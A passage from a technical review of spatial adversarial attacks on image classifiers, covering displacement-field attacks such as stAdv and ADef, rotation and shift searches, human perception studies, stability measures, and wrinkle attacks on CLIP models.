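These networks date from 2018 or earlier and had no defence, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Networks with adversarial training are harder to fool, but newer architectures don't seem to help by themselves. In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reran stAdv on five undefended ImageNet networks, including two vision transformers, and it succeeded on 100 per cent of images for each.

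The two attacks define success differently. ADef succeeds if it causes an error with a total field whose T-norm is at most 3 pixels. That is more than a tenth of the width of a digit, but the average T-norm was only about 0.6 pixel on ImageNet and 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on MNIST.

stAdv has a penalty but no limit. If an image is hard to attack, the solver can accept a rougher field, and the attack still counts as a success. A rate of 100 per cent therefore means that some field fooled the network on every image, without saying how large the fields were. Xiao and colleagues report average sizes separately, but without a unit. Their root-mean-square offset is 0.0002 for ImageNet-like photographs and 0.05 for MNIST. If these were pixels, the movement in the photographs would hardly change any stored intensity, so they are probably fractions of the image width. They would then correspond to about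 0.06 pixel for the photographs and 1.5 pixels for the digits.

The size of the deformation needed also depends on the target label. When Alaifari and colleagues deformed one handwritten 9 to be classified as each of the other digits, the T-norm was 0.57 for a target of 4 but 2.53 for a target of 1. Some of their successful deformations gave the digit features of the target class, such as a 4 whose top curved slightly towards a 9. Such an image is an adversarial example only if a person would still read it as a 4, which the success rates don't measure.

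Xiao and colleagues also tried to undo their attack by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. This restored the correct label for 59 to 80 per cent of attacked digits and 45 to 50 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images. When they added the averaging to the network as an extra layer and attacked the two together, the success rate returned to nearly 100 per cent. The blur is differentiable, so an attacker who knows about it can include it in the gradient calculation.

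In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) doubt that such an attacker is realistic, because someone who can read the model's parameters and alter images inside its data stream could just as well change the prediction directly. This is a fair objection to using white-box attacks to predict what criminals will do. It matters less if the purpose is to measure robustness, since a network that fails under a half-pixel deformation has a weakness whether or not anyone exploits it.

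### What the smoothness penalty does and does not prevent

Without a smoothness requirement, a dense field such as the earlier chessboard pattern can act much like additive noise. On a greyscale image, interpolation lets a pixel take any value between the darkest and lightest points within the allowed displacement. The attacker can then set each value almost freely near edges and in textured areas, which amounts to an additive attack with a large per-pixel budget there and almost none in flat areas.

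A dense displacement field is also high-dimensional. On a greyscale image, it has two offsets per pixel, whereas an additive attack has one value per pixel, so the attacker has a larger space to search. A spatial attack therefore doesn't necessarily bend the image gently or have few degrees of freedom.

The total-variation penalty discourages isolated movements. If one pixel moves by half a pixel while its four neighbours stay put, L_flow rises by 4, which adds 0.2 to the objective when λ = 0.05. The movement then lowers the objective overall only if it reduces the gap between the scores by more than 0.2. With λ = 0.0005, at the bottom of the range that Xiao and colleagues searched, this threshold is only 0.002. How well the penalty prevents local shuffling therefore depends heavily on λ, which the attacker chooses.

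Moving a block of pixels together adds less to the objective than moving the same number of isolated pixels, because only the pairs along the block's border contribute. At λ = 0.05, shifting a 10 × 10 block by half a pixel adds 2, whereas shifting a hundred isolated pixels by the same amount adds 20. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a uniform shift of the whole image adds nothing, however large the shift. They also give the example of a small ball that flies quickly across an otherwise still scene. The total variation is low because the ball is small, yet a viewer easily sees the change.

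The penalty L_flow is also the same for a sudden tear and a gradual stretch, although the stretch usually looks more natural. If the offsets along a row of pixels rise from 0 to 1 between two neighbours, the single difference is 1. If they rise over ten equal steps, the ten differences of 0.1 also add up to 1.

A rotation, in contrast, incurs a large penalty. Turning a 224 × 224 image by one degree makes every pair of neighbouring offsets differ by about 0.017 pixel. Over the whole image, L_flow comes to about 3,500, which adds 174 to the objective at λ = 0.05. Moving 870 isolated pixels by half a pixel each would add the same amount. The penalty favours small movements in a few places and doesn't rank deformations by how natural they look, since an image rotated by one degree looks normal.

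The fields that Xiao and colleagues found are locally smooth, but the larger offsets lie near the edges of objects and sometimes point in different directions along the same edge. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90 per cent of the displacement fell on the bike, even though other objects were in view.

ADef allows a more direct test of how much the attack depends on rough fields, because the width of its filter sets the smoothness. On Inception-v3, the success rate fell from 99.12 per cent without a filter to 95.91 per cent with a filter of standard deviation 2 pixels, 86.66 per cent at 4 pixels and 67.54 per cent at 8. Part of this decline comes from the 3-pixel limit, because smoother fields need longer displacements. Alaifari and colleagues count a misclassified image as a failure if its field exceeds the limit, even when the image looks natural, and they consider the limit rather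 conservative for smooth fields. The true success rate of very smooth deformations is probably higher than 67.54 per cent, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Whether people notice

No formula for smoothness captures what people see, so Xiao and colleagues asked human judges to compare attacked images with their originals. They used 600 images from an ImageNet-compatible collection. In each trial, a judge saw an original and its attacked version side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. The 93 judges made 2,740 judgements and chose the attacked image in 47.01 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

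The difference of three percentage points is small but probably real, since chance alone would rarely produce a deviation of more than two points in 2,740 independent judgements. The result supports the claim that the deformed images look realistic at a glance, but it doesn't show that a careful observer would miss the change, because the judges had little time and weren't asked whether the two pictures were the same.

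Two later studies tested this and gave people more time. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021), the pictures stayed on screen until the participant answered. Participants judged 50.51 per cent of stAdv images to be the same as the original, compared with 87.01 per cent for pairs that really were identical. Liu and colleagues gave participants up to 100 seconds per image and let them zoom in. Those participants detected the change in more than 90 per cent of stAdv images.

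These two studies come from researchers who were promoting rival attacks, and the result depends on how strongly stAdv deforms the images. Both studies report LPIPS, which measures the visual difference between two images by comparing the features a neural network computes from each. The average for stAdv was 0.021 on the photographs that Aydin and colleagues attacked, but 0.160 in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, nearly eight times as high. The 90 per cent figure may therefore reflect unusually strong deformations as well as the longer viewing time.

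People can notice that an image has been changed and still recognise what it shows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could still identify the objects. The attack therefore succeeds by the definition of an adversarial example, although it would fail against a human inspector who has the original for comparison.

### Other ways to use a dense field

Aydin and colleagues hide the deformation by splitting the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, then warping only the colour channels. People see fine detail mainly through brightness, so the outlines appear to stay in place while the colours shift slightly. The attack needs no smoothness penalty. It fooled the networks on 98.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 96.1 per cent of ImageNet-like photographs, against 97.3 and 98.8 per cent for stAdv. When they limited each offset to less than one pixel, the rates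 fell to 88.8 and 86.8 per cent. In their user study, participants judged 77.53 per cent of the colour-shifted images to be the same as the original.

These rates exclude pictures with little colour, which made up about 15 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test set. Converting every input to greyscale would prevent the attack, but Aydin and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy on clean images from 93.7 to 86.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6 to 79.5 per cent on the photographs.

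SSTA, the attack by Liu and colleagues, uses a separate network to mark the most prominent object and moves pixels only in that region. If the attack fails after a set number of iterations, it enlarges the region. It replaces the total-variation penalty with a cap on the size of the field. The attack succeeded on 99.86 to 100 per cent of images across the same five networks, and participants judged 88.98 per cent of its images to be unmodified. Its success with so small an area is consistent with the mountain-bike example, where stAdv concentrated on the object even without this restriction.

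The attacks described so far compute a new field for each image. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a generator network to produce one field for all images. This field can't follow the edges of any particular image, but the attacker can apply it without further optimisation. Training uses the logarithm of each image's loss to prevent a few easily fooled images from dominating.

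Zhang and colleagues also replace the total-variation penalty with a fixed budget. They argue that the right penalty weight may differ between datasets, which leaves the size of the distortion unclear. Their generator therefore scales each field to a fixed root-mean-square difference between neighbouring offsets, normally 0.1. Above 0.1, the distortion became noticeable in some pictures, especially where straight lines became curved.

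Their highest success rates, about 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 and up to 99.24 per cent on ImageNet, came from combining the universal field with universal additive noise. The noise alone, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, fooled the networks on 84 to 89 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 91 to 97 per cent of ImageNet images. Adding the field raised the rate by about 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the network. These figures therefore do not show that a single deformation can by itself fool a network on almost every image.

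### Recent changes to the method

The basic objective of stAdv is still in use. *ARMOR* (2026), which attacks classifiers that distinguish real from fake images, also minimises an adversarial loss plus a weighted smoothness term for the displacement field. Deformation is one of several attacks in the system, which can also blend their outputs. The system selects the result that scores best on a combination of attack confidence and similarity to the original image.

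*AutoFFS* (2026), which deforms three-dimensional scans for planning facial surgery, optimises the offsets of control points rather than an independent offset at every position. It also penalises bending energy, the average squared second derivative of the field. This penalty avoids two of the weaknesses of total variation. A rotation has no bending energy, because its offsets change at a constant rate across the image. A sudden tear has much more bending energy than a gradual stretch. For the row of offsets that rises from 0 to 1, the squared second differences add up to 2 if the rise is sudden but only 0.02 if it takes ten steps.

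*AutoFFS* attacks several classifiers at once, with a loss that gives the most weight to the classifier that is hardest to fool. It combines their losses with the log-sum-exp function, log(e^a + e^b + …), a smooth approximation of the maximum. This lets every classifier contribute to the gradient, whereas the maximum would use only one at a time. For three classifiers with losses of 3, 1 and 0, the combined loss is about 3.17, and their gradients have weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

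*SRAW-Attack* (2026), an attack on radar image recognition, uses a thin-plate spline. The attacker moves a set of control points, and the spline fills in the displacement everywhere else, as if the picture were on a thin metal sheet pinned at those points. Solving one system of linear equations gives the spline's coefficients. The paper's reason for using a spline is that it restricts the search to a low-dimensional family of smooth fields, which makes the optimisation more stable. The field is smooth by construction, so its smoothness doesn't depend on the weight of a penalty.

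A more flexible deformation isn't always more useful when the attacker has no access to the target model. Liang and colleagues crafted additive noise on one model to fool others, and compared several deformations as ways to vary the images during crafting. Noise made with a perspective change, which has eight free parameters, had an average success rate of 80.7 per cent. A thin-plate spline with eighteen parameters stayed below 75 per cent at its best setting, and smoothed dense fields also did worse than the perspective change. The deformations only helped to produce the noise, so these tests don't show how well the same fields would transfer as attacks on their own.

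## Attacks with only a few parameters

A parameterised deformation uses a smooth formula to compute every pixel's offset from a few numbers, so neighbouring pixels move by similar amounts without a penalty, filter or cap. Many such deformations also happen without an attacker, for example when someone tilts a camera or lays a page askew on a scanner.

### Formulas that generate a field

A rotation gives each pixel the value from another position in the original image. With positions measured in pixels from the centre, a rotation by 10 degrees gives the pixel at (100, 0) the value from (98.5, 17.4). The angle is the only parameter. Adding horizontal and vertical shifts makes three parameters, and adding a scale factor, which enlarges or shrinks the image, makes four. Transformations with these four parameters are called similarity transformations.

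An affine deformation, with its six parameters, can also turn a square into a slanted parallelogram, but parallel lines stay parallel. A homography, or projective deformation, lets them converge, as the edges of a road do in a photograph:

n′ = (h₁n + h₂m + h₃) / (h₇n + h₈m + 1)

m′ = (h₄n + h₅m + h₆) / (h₇n + h₈m + 1).

A projective transformation has eight parameters. If h₁ and h₅ are 1, h₇ is 0.001 and the rest are 0, the pixel at n = 100 on the central row takes its value from n = 90.9, and the one at n = −100 takes its value from n = −111.1. The right side of the picture grows and the left side shrinks, as if the scene had turned slightly. An attacker can also choose where the four corners go and solve for the eight parameters, since each corner gives two equations.

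All these maps keep straight lines straight. A thin-plate spline, the pinned metal sheet used in *SRAW-Attack*, can bend them. The attacker picks N control points in the new image and a source position for each. The spline for the horizontal coordinate is

n′ = a₀ + a₁n + a₂m + w₁U(r₁) + … + w_N U(r_N), with U(r) = r² ln r,

where rᵢ is the distance from (n, m) to control point i. A second spline of the same form gives m′. Each has N + 3 coefficients. The control points supply N equations, and three side conditions supply the rest: the weights wᵢ must add up to zero, and so must their products with each coordinate of the control points. The attacker is therefore free to choose 2N numbers. *Teaching AI the Anatomy Behind the Scan* (2024), which uses a three-dimensional version for medical images, describes the spline as the map that meets every control point exactly with the least bending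 energy.

The calculation needs little computing if the control points in the new image stay fixed and only their source positions move. *Single View Distortion Correction using Semantic Guidance* (2019) works this way, with 16 control points, to straighten distorted photographs. The matrix of the linear system depends only on the fixed points, so the program inverts it just once. Every pixel's source position is then a weighted sum of the 16 control points' source positions, with fixed weights.

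More control points allow finer bends but weaken the guarantee that the field will look natural. *Semi-Supervised Coupled Thin-Plate Spline Model for Rotation Correction and Beyond* (2024), also about repairing photographs, shows a lamp post bent by too many control points.

The cosine basis that Alfarra and colleagues use needs no control points. For an image of width W and height H, with n and m now counted from a corner, the horizontal offset is

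Σ A_ij cos(πi(n + ½)/W) cos(πj(m + ½)/H), with i and j running from 0 to k − 1.

The vertical offset has its own k² weights, so there are 2k² parameters. The weight A₀₀ shifts the whole picture, because its cosine terms equal 1 everywhere. A₁₀ stretches or squeezes it horizontally, most strongly in the middle. Using sines instead of cosines keeps the border of the picture in place, because the offset is zero there.

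### What changes in the search

An attacker can still follow the gradient. The slope of the score with respect to a parameter θ is

Σ D(u) · ∂τ(u)/∂θ, summed over all pixels u,

where D(u) is again the effect of moving pixel u. A dense field can move each pixel in its own best direction, but one parameter moves them all together, and their effects partly cancel.

An attack with few parameters generally needs larger movements than a dense one, as the four-pixel row from the description of ADef shows. In that example, D was 0.4 at pixel 2 and −0.2 at pixel 3, and ADef moved the two pixels in opposite directions. A shift moves both in the same direction, so the score rises by only 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 per pixel of shift. Raising g from −0.1 to zero therefore takes a shift of half a pixel, whereas the longest offset in ADef's first step was 0.2 pixels.

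An attacker can search the whole range of a deformation that has only a few parameters. Ten values per parameter give 1,000 combinations for a rotation with a shift, a million for an affine deformation and a hundred million for a homography. A spline with nine control points gives 10¹⁸, which is too many to search. Exhaustive search is therefore realistic for up to about three or four parameters.

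### The smallest transformation that changes the label

*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest rotation, shift, change of scale or combination of these that changes a classifier's label. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) credits Fawzi and Frossard with the first evidence that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

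"Smallest" needs a definition, because degrees and pixels are different units. Fawzi and Frossard transform the image gradually and add up the small ℓ2 changes along the way. Their score is the length of the shortest such path divided by the ℓ2 norm of the image. The direct ℓ2 distance between the original and transformed images would be a poor choice, since it stops growing once an object has moved clear of its old position. For the black-and-white edge discussed earlier, a shift of four pixels gives a direct distance of about 30, but each pixel of movement adds 15 to the path, which makes 60. The image has a norm of about 158, so the score is 0.38.

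Manitest places a grid over the transformations, with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. Starting from no transformation at all, it works outward in order of path length and queries the classifier at each grid point. The first point where the label changes is the nearest one on the grid, up to errors in the computed path lengths. The classifier's score is the average over many images, and a higher score means that it tolerates larger transformations. On MNIST, Fawzi and Frossard found:

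| Classifier | Test error | Shifts | Scaling and rotation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1.4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scattering classifier | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The support vector machine is an older classifier with no built-in way to handle changes in position. The scattering classifier computes its features with fixed filters that mathematicians designed for stability under deformation. Test error alone doesn't predict the scores. When Fawzi and Frossard added randomly transformed digits to the support vector machine's training set, its score for all three transformations rose by around 50 per cent and overtook that of the convolutional network, which was trained without such additions.

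Scores on CIFAR-10 were much lower. For images with average or lower scores, people could hardly tell the transformed picture from the original. Adding a third convolutional layer lowered the test error only from 25.0 to 22.7 per cent but raised the score substantially.

The computation Manitest needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaced the grid with gradient steps in a method called ManiFool. Each step starts from the pixel changes that would most reduce the correct label's lead over a chosen rival. A rotation or shift can't produce those changes exactly, so ManiFool finds the parameter changes that come closest in the least-squares sense. It applies the resulting transformation to the image and repeats until the label changes. It does this for several of the most probable rival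 labels and keeps the smallest transformation found.

On 1,000 MNIST digits, Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods. The times are averages per image.

| Transformations | Parameters | ManiFool | Manitest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 in 2.6 s | 1.54 in 2.7 s |
| Rotation and shifts | 3 | 1.40 in 3.6 s | 1.33 in 23.9 s |
| Scaling and shifts | 3 | 1.41 in 6.2 s | 1.32 in 34.6 s |
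| All three | 4 | 1.26 in 3.1 s | 1.25 in 29.5 s |

ManiFool found transformations that were on average 1 to 9 per cent longer than Manitest's, but it ran five to ten times as fast with three or four parameters. This speed made it feasible to test ImageNet networks. Among networks of the same design, such as the ResNets, deeper ones tolerated larger transformations. This didn't always hold between designs, since ResNet-18 scored below the shallower VGG-16.

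Kanbak and colleagues also used ManiFool for training. After one extra pass over the CIFAR-10 training images, each altered by a fooling affine transformation, a network's score rose from 1.13 to 1.78. Random affine transformations of similar size raised it to 1.55.

### Random tries, a grid and gradients compared

Engstrom and colleagues set limits in degrees and pixels, which are easier to relate to the tilt of a camera than a path length is, and measured how many images the network still classified correctly. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10 per cent of the image size, which is 3 pixels each way on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels each way on ImageNet photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. They filled the gaps at the border with black pixels.

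Three attacks searched this range. The grid attack tried every combination of 31 angles (2 degrees apart), five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 transformations. The worst-of-ten attack drew ten transformations at random and kept the one on which the network did worst. The gradient attack started at a random point and took 200 steps to increase the network's loss, which grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct label. Each step was 0.01 of the parameter range, so 200 steps were enough to cross the whole range twice.

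The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training, and adds the result of a single random transformation.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

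The grid fooled the networks on 74 per cent of correctly classified digits, 97 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 59 per cent of ImageNet photographs. The networks, including a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, are old designs, so these percentages may not hold for current models, and the comparison between the attacks is more informative. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps fooled the networks about as often as one random transformation, and ten random transformations fooled them far more often.

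Rotations and shifts reduce accuracy more together than separately. When Engstrom and colleagues attacked MNIST classifiers with grid search, accuracy was 89.8 per cent with shifts alone, 71.0 per cent with rotations alone, and 26.0 per cent with both. On CIFAR-10, rotations caused most of the loss, reducing accuracy to 24.7 per cent on their own.

Rotating and shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, but this loss of information doesn't explain the network's errors. Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, which kept all of its content in view, and trained new networks on these images. The grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8 to 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6 to 15.4 per cent on ImageNet. Pixel-norm adversarial training didn't prevent the errors either, although training on the worst of ten random transformations helped considerably.

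The grid also leaves some shifts and rotations untested. On ImageNet its shifts are 12 pixels apart and its rotations are 2 degrees apart, which moves the corner of the image by about 7 pixels. So 31.4 per cent is only an upper bound on the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly over the whole range.

### Why gradients fail

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images as the angle and the horizontal shift varied. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the plots show many separate peaks, most of them too low to change the predicted label. A gradient attack climbs the nearest peak and stops there. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is too small to guide the attack. The angles that fool a network also fall in separate ranges, so a photograph may be misclassified at 8 degrees, correctly classified at 12 and misclassified again at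 20.

Additive attacks don't normally have this problem. Earlier work on pixel budgets found that gradient ascent from different starting points reaches local maxima with similar loss values, so it hardly matters which one the attack finds.

The size of the movements may explain part of the difference. The slope of an interpolated image depends only on the four pixels around each source point, so it is reliable for movements of about one pixel. ADef and stAdv rarely need larger movements, because they can tune each offset separately. On a 299 × 299 photograph, a rotation of 0.27 degrees moves the corner by one pixel, and the allowed range is 60 degrees wide. The gradient at one angle is therefore a poor guide to the loss ten degrees away. With only three parameters, the attack also has few directions in which to escape a poor local maximum.

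The gradient attack started from a single random point. Restarting it ten times would presumably have made it at least as strong as the worst of ten, but would take 2,000 gradient computations per image. The full grid needs only 775 runs of the network and no gradients, so an attacker would have little reason to prefer the restarted gradient attack.

ManiFool also follows gradients, but it nearly matched exhaustive search on MNIST. Unlike Engstrom and colleagues' attack, it tries several rival labels in turn, adjusts its step length, and has no limit on the size of the transformation, so it can continue until the label changes. It may do less well on photographs, where the loss has more peaks. Kanbak and colleagues compared it with exhaustive search only on MNIST, and Engstrom and colleagues doubt that it comes close to the true minimum in general.

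### Why ten tries are often enough

If a fraction q of the allowed transformations of an image fool the network, ten random tries include at least one that does with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, which is 89 per cent for q = 0.2, 40 per cent for q = 0.05 and 10 per cent for q = 0.01. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images have only a few fooling transformations, but that for a sizeable minority at least a fifth of the grid points cause an error, so random tries quickly find one.

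Some images are much more fragile to random transformations than others. On CIFAR-10, one random transformation leaves 60.9 per cent accuracy. If every image were equally fragile, ten independent tries would leave 0.609¹⁰, or 0.7 per cent. The actual figure is 20.1 per cent, because the errors concentrate on the fragile images. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1 per cent, but the actual figure is 47.8 per cent.

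Ten tries cover about 1.3 per cent of the grid, yet on CIFAR-10 they produce about four fifths of the accuracy loss caused by searching the full grid. The share is about 63 per cent on ImageNet and 35 per cent on MNIST, where transformations that fool the model are rarer.

These attacks need only the network's outputs, so they work as black-box attacks, and the attacker can choose all ten transformations in advance.

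### Typical deformations

Accuracy under a single random transformation measures how a network handles a typical deformation, while accuracy under the grid search approximates the worst case. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 60.9 per cent under a random transformation and 2.8 per cent under the grid search. Typical-case and worst-case measures can also rank networks differently. Kanbak and colleagues found that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 withstood random transformations better than the VGG networks did, but the order was different when they compared the networks by the smallest transformation that fooled each one.

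Studying typical behaviour beyond rotations and shifts requires a rule for drawing smooth fields at random. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, derived one from a principle in statistical physics. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that another smooth deformation can undo.) They fix the average roughness of the fields, measured by the sum of the squared slopes of the offsets over the image. Among all probability distributions with that roughness, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most random and so adds no further preference.

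With positions u and v running from 0 to 1 across the image, each component of the field is a sum of sine waves,

Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv), over positive whole numbers i and j with i² + j² ≤ c².

The weights C_ij are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²). The variance follows from the roughness constraint, because each wave contributes to the roughness in proportion to C_ij²(i² + j²) and at maximum entropy every wave contributes the same amount on average. Finer waves therefore have smaller weights. T, which Petrini and colleagues call a temperature, sets the overall strength, and the cutoff c limits how fine the bends can be.

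For c = 3, only four waves qualify: (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). The horizontal and vertical components each have one random weight per wave, so a deformation is set by eight random numbers. On a 32 × 32 image, a root-mean-square displacement of one pixel requires T ≈ 0.0019. At that value, the weight of the broadest wave, (1,1), has a standard deviation of about one pixel, and the weight of the finest, (2,2), about half a pixel.

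If T is too large, the field folds, so neighbouring parts of the picture swap places and shapes break up. If T is too small, the pixels move by much less than their own width, and the result depends mainly on the interpolation method. Petrini and colleagues therefore made most of their measurements at an average displacement of one pixel.

### Relative stability

Their measure compares the network's response to a deformation with its response to noise:

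R_f = ⟨‖f(x^τ) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩.

Here f is the network's output, and η is random noise whose ℓ2 norm equals the average norm of the pixel changes that the deformations cause. The angle brackets stand for the median over test images and random draws. If R_f is 1, a typical deformation changes the output as much as noise of the same pixel norm does. If R_f is 0.01, the deformation changes the output a tenth as much as the noise does, because R_f compares squared changes.

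Before training, every network that Petrini and colleagues tested had an R_f of about 1. Training lowered R_f to between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNets and EfficientNets, two modern convolutional designs, on four image datasets. These networks also reached low values without shifted or deformed training images, so data augmentation did not cause the stability. On CIFAR-10, R_f began to fall only at around 1,000 training images and kept falling as the number grew.

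LeNet, an early convolutional network, reached an R_f of only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives input from the whole image, training increased R_f. Petrini's later thesis, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), also reports that fully connected networks can be poor at learning deformation invariance.

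For 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, test error was close to 0.2√R_f, so an R_f of 0.01 corresponds to an error of 2 per cent and 0.1 to about 6 per cent. The correlation between the logarithms of test error and R_f was 0.97. The corresponding correlation was only 0.62 for the response to deformations alone, scaled by how much the output varies between different images.

The correlation is weaker on other datasets. It was 0.94 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), but only 0.75 on MNIST and 0.74 on a reduced version of ImageNet. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers) it was 0.81, and the response to deformations alone had a slightly stronger correlation of 0.87. These correlations don't show that lowering R_f would by itself make a network more accurate.

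Because R_f is a ratio, it can be low either because a network is less sensitive to deformations or because it is more sensitive to noise. With more training data, the networks became more sensitive to noise in every case, but their sensitivity to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others. Part of the improvement in R_f therefore comes from greater sensitivity to noise, and a network whose R_f has fallen isn't necessarily more stable under deformation.

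Even so, the result suggests that a typical smooth deformation disturbs a well-trained convolutional network less than its pixel norm implies. The deformation lies far outside the certified ball around the image, but the network reacts to it much less than to noise of the same pixel norm.

### Stable on average, wrong at the worst point

An R_f of 0.01 is compatible with the failures that Engstrom and colleagues found. R_f is a median, so if two out of ten deformations of every image cause a large change in the output, it can be the same as if none did, yet ten random tries would find an error on 89 per cent of images. R_f also measures how far the output moves, not whether the label changes, and a small movement is enough to change the label close to a decision boundary.

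The gap between a typical deformation and the worst one widens with the number of parameters. If the score changes linearly with K parameters, a random parameter change typically changes the score by only 1/√K as much as the worst change of the same length. This ratio is 0.58 for three parameters, 0.35 for the eight weights in the sine-wave example, and 0.003 for the 100,352 offsets of a dense field on a 224 × 224 image. Random tries are therefore effective for finding harmful rotations and shifts but almost useless for finding a harmful dense field, for which the attacker needs gradients.

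Petrini and colleagues suggest that their family of fields could also be used for attacks. They leave open whether networks trained to resist such attacks would have a lower R_f.

### A mathematical bound on the response

Measurements like R_f cover only the deformations that have been tested. Stéphane Mallat's *Group Invariant Scattering* (2012) proves a theorem about all deformations for one type of network, the scattering transform, which is a convolutional network with fixed filters. The network filters the image with wavelets, which are short wave patterns of various sizes and orientations, and takes the absolute value of the results. It repeats these steps for a chosen number of layers L and averages the outputs of each layer over windows about 2^J pixels wide.

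Leaving out a logarithmic factor, Mallat's bound on the scattering features S is

‖S(x^τ) − S(x)‖₂ ≤ C · L · ‖x‖₂ · (2^(−J) max|τ| + max|∇τ| + max|∇²τ|).

The bound holds for every smooth field whose slope max|∇τ| is at most ½. The first term in the brackets is the longest displacement divided by the width of the averaging window, so a shift much shorter than the window matters little. The second term measures stretching and rotation, and the third measures how abruptly the stretching changes from place to place.

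With 32-pixel windows on a 224 × 224 image, a three-pixel shift gives 3/32 ≈ 0.09 for the sum in brackets. A one-degree rotation moves the corners by 2.75 pixels and has a slope of 0.017, which gives about 0.10. The chessboard field is too rough for the theorem to apply. Edge contrast matters only through the norm of the whole image. For stripes one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift changes the pixels by 1.4 times the norm of the image, but the sum in brackets is only 1/32.

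Averaging alone would make features stable under shifts, but it would also erase fine detail. Wavelets keep more of that detail. Stretching an image by 1 per cent changes a wave with 100 cycles across the image into one with about 99. A Fourier transform records these two frequencies separately, while a wavelet for fine detail covers a band wide enough to include both.

The theorem covers the worst case, but it doesn't certify a given image. It proves that a constant C exists without giving a useful value for it, and it applies to the features rather than the label a classifier derives from them. A linear classifier's score can change by at most the norm of its weights times the bound, so large weights can undo the stability. In Fawzi and Frossard's tests, the scattering classifier tolerated clearly larger shifts than the convolutional network (2.1 against 1.7) but did slightly worse on scaling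 with rotation (1.8 against 1.9).

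## Effects on vision-language models, segmentation, radar and medical imaging

Researchers have also tested deformed images on larger and more specialised systems than the classifiers in the previous two sections. These include vision-language models, which take an image together with text and can write captions or answer questions about the image. Most attacks on these models add something to the input. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) formally defines an attack as an added perturbation with a bounded norm. Fewer studies deform the image, and some of those also change its brightness or colours, which can make it hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the deformation.

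### Simulated wrinkles

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, attacked vision-language models with a simulation of creased paper or cloth. They start with an imaginary height map over the picture, built from ripples that spread out from random centres. At distance d from its centre, a ripple has the height

a · sin(ωπd) · e^(−λd),

where a sets the height, ω the frequency and λ how quickly the ripple dies away. (Medium-sized ripples average a sine and a cosine.) The map adds up two to four large ripples, four to six medium ones and six to eight small ones. Each pixel's offset is the slope of the map at that point multiplied by a strength γ, so a single ripple moves the picture most on its flanks and not at all along its crest.

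By a count of the attack's formulas, the attacker chooses 17 numbers: 13 for the ripples, two for the horizontal and vertical strengths, and two for a brightness change. The ripple centres add another 24 to 36 coordinates, which the attack draws at random for each trial, keeping the ones that work best.

The attack is black-box and needs only the model's probabilities for the labels. A genetic algorithm keeps eight candidate settings for the wrinkles, scores them, recombines and mutates the better ones, and adds some new random settings. It tests up to 350 wrinkled versions of each image. Until the label changes, 70 per cent of a candidate's score depends on how far the probability of the correct label has fallen and 30 per cent on how similar the image is to the original. After that, the score depends only on similarity, so the search favours milder wrinkles that still change the label.

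Hu and colleagues ran the search against four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 300 photographs from 30 categories. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each label and picking the closest. The table gives the accuracy on these images and includes, for comparison, two attacks that change only the lighting.

| CLIP model | Clean | Shadow attack | Illumination attack (ITA) | Wrinkles |
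|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 84% | 46% | 43% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 82% | 64% | 58% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 95% | 84% | 66% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 79% | 51% | 42% |

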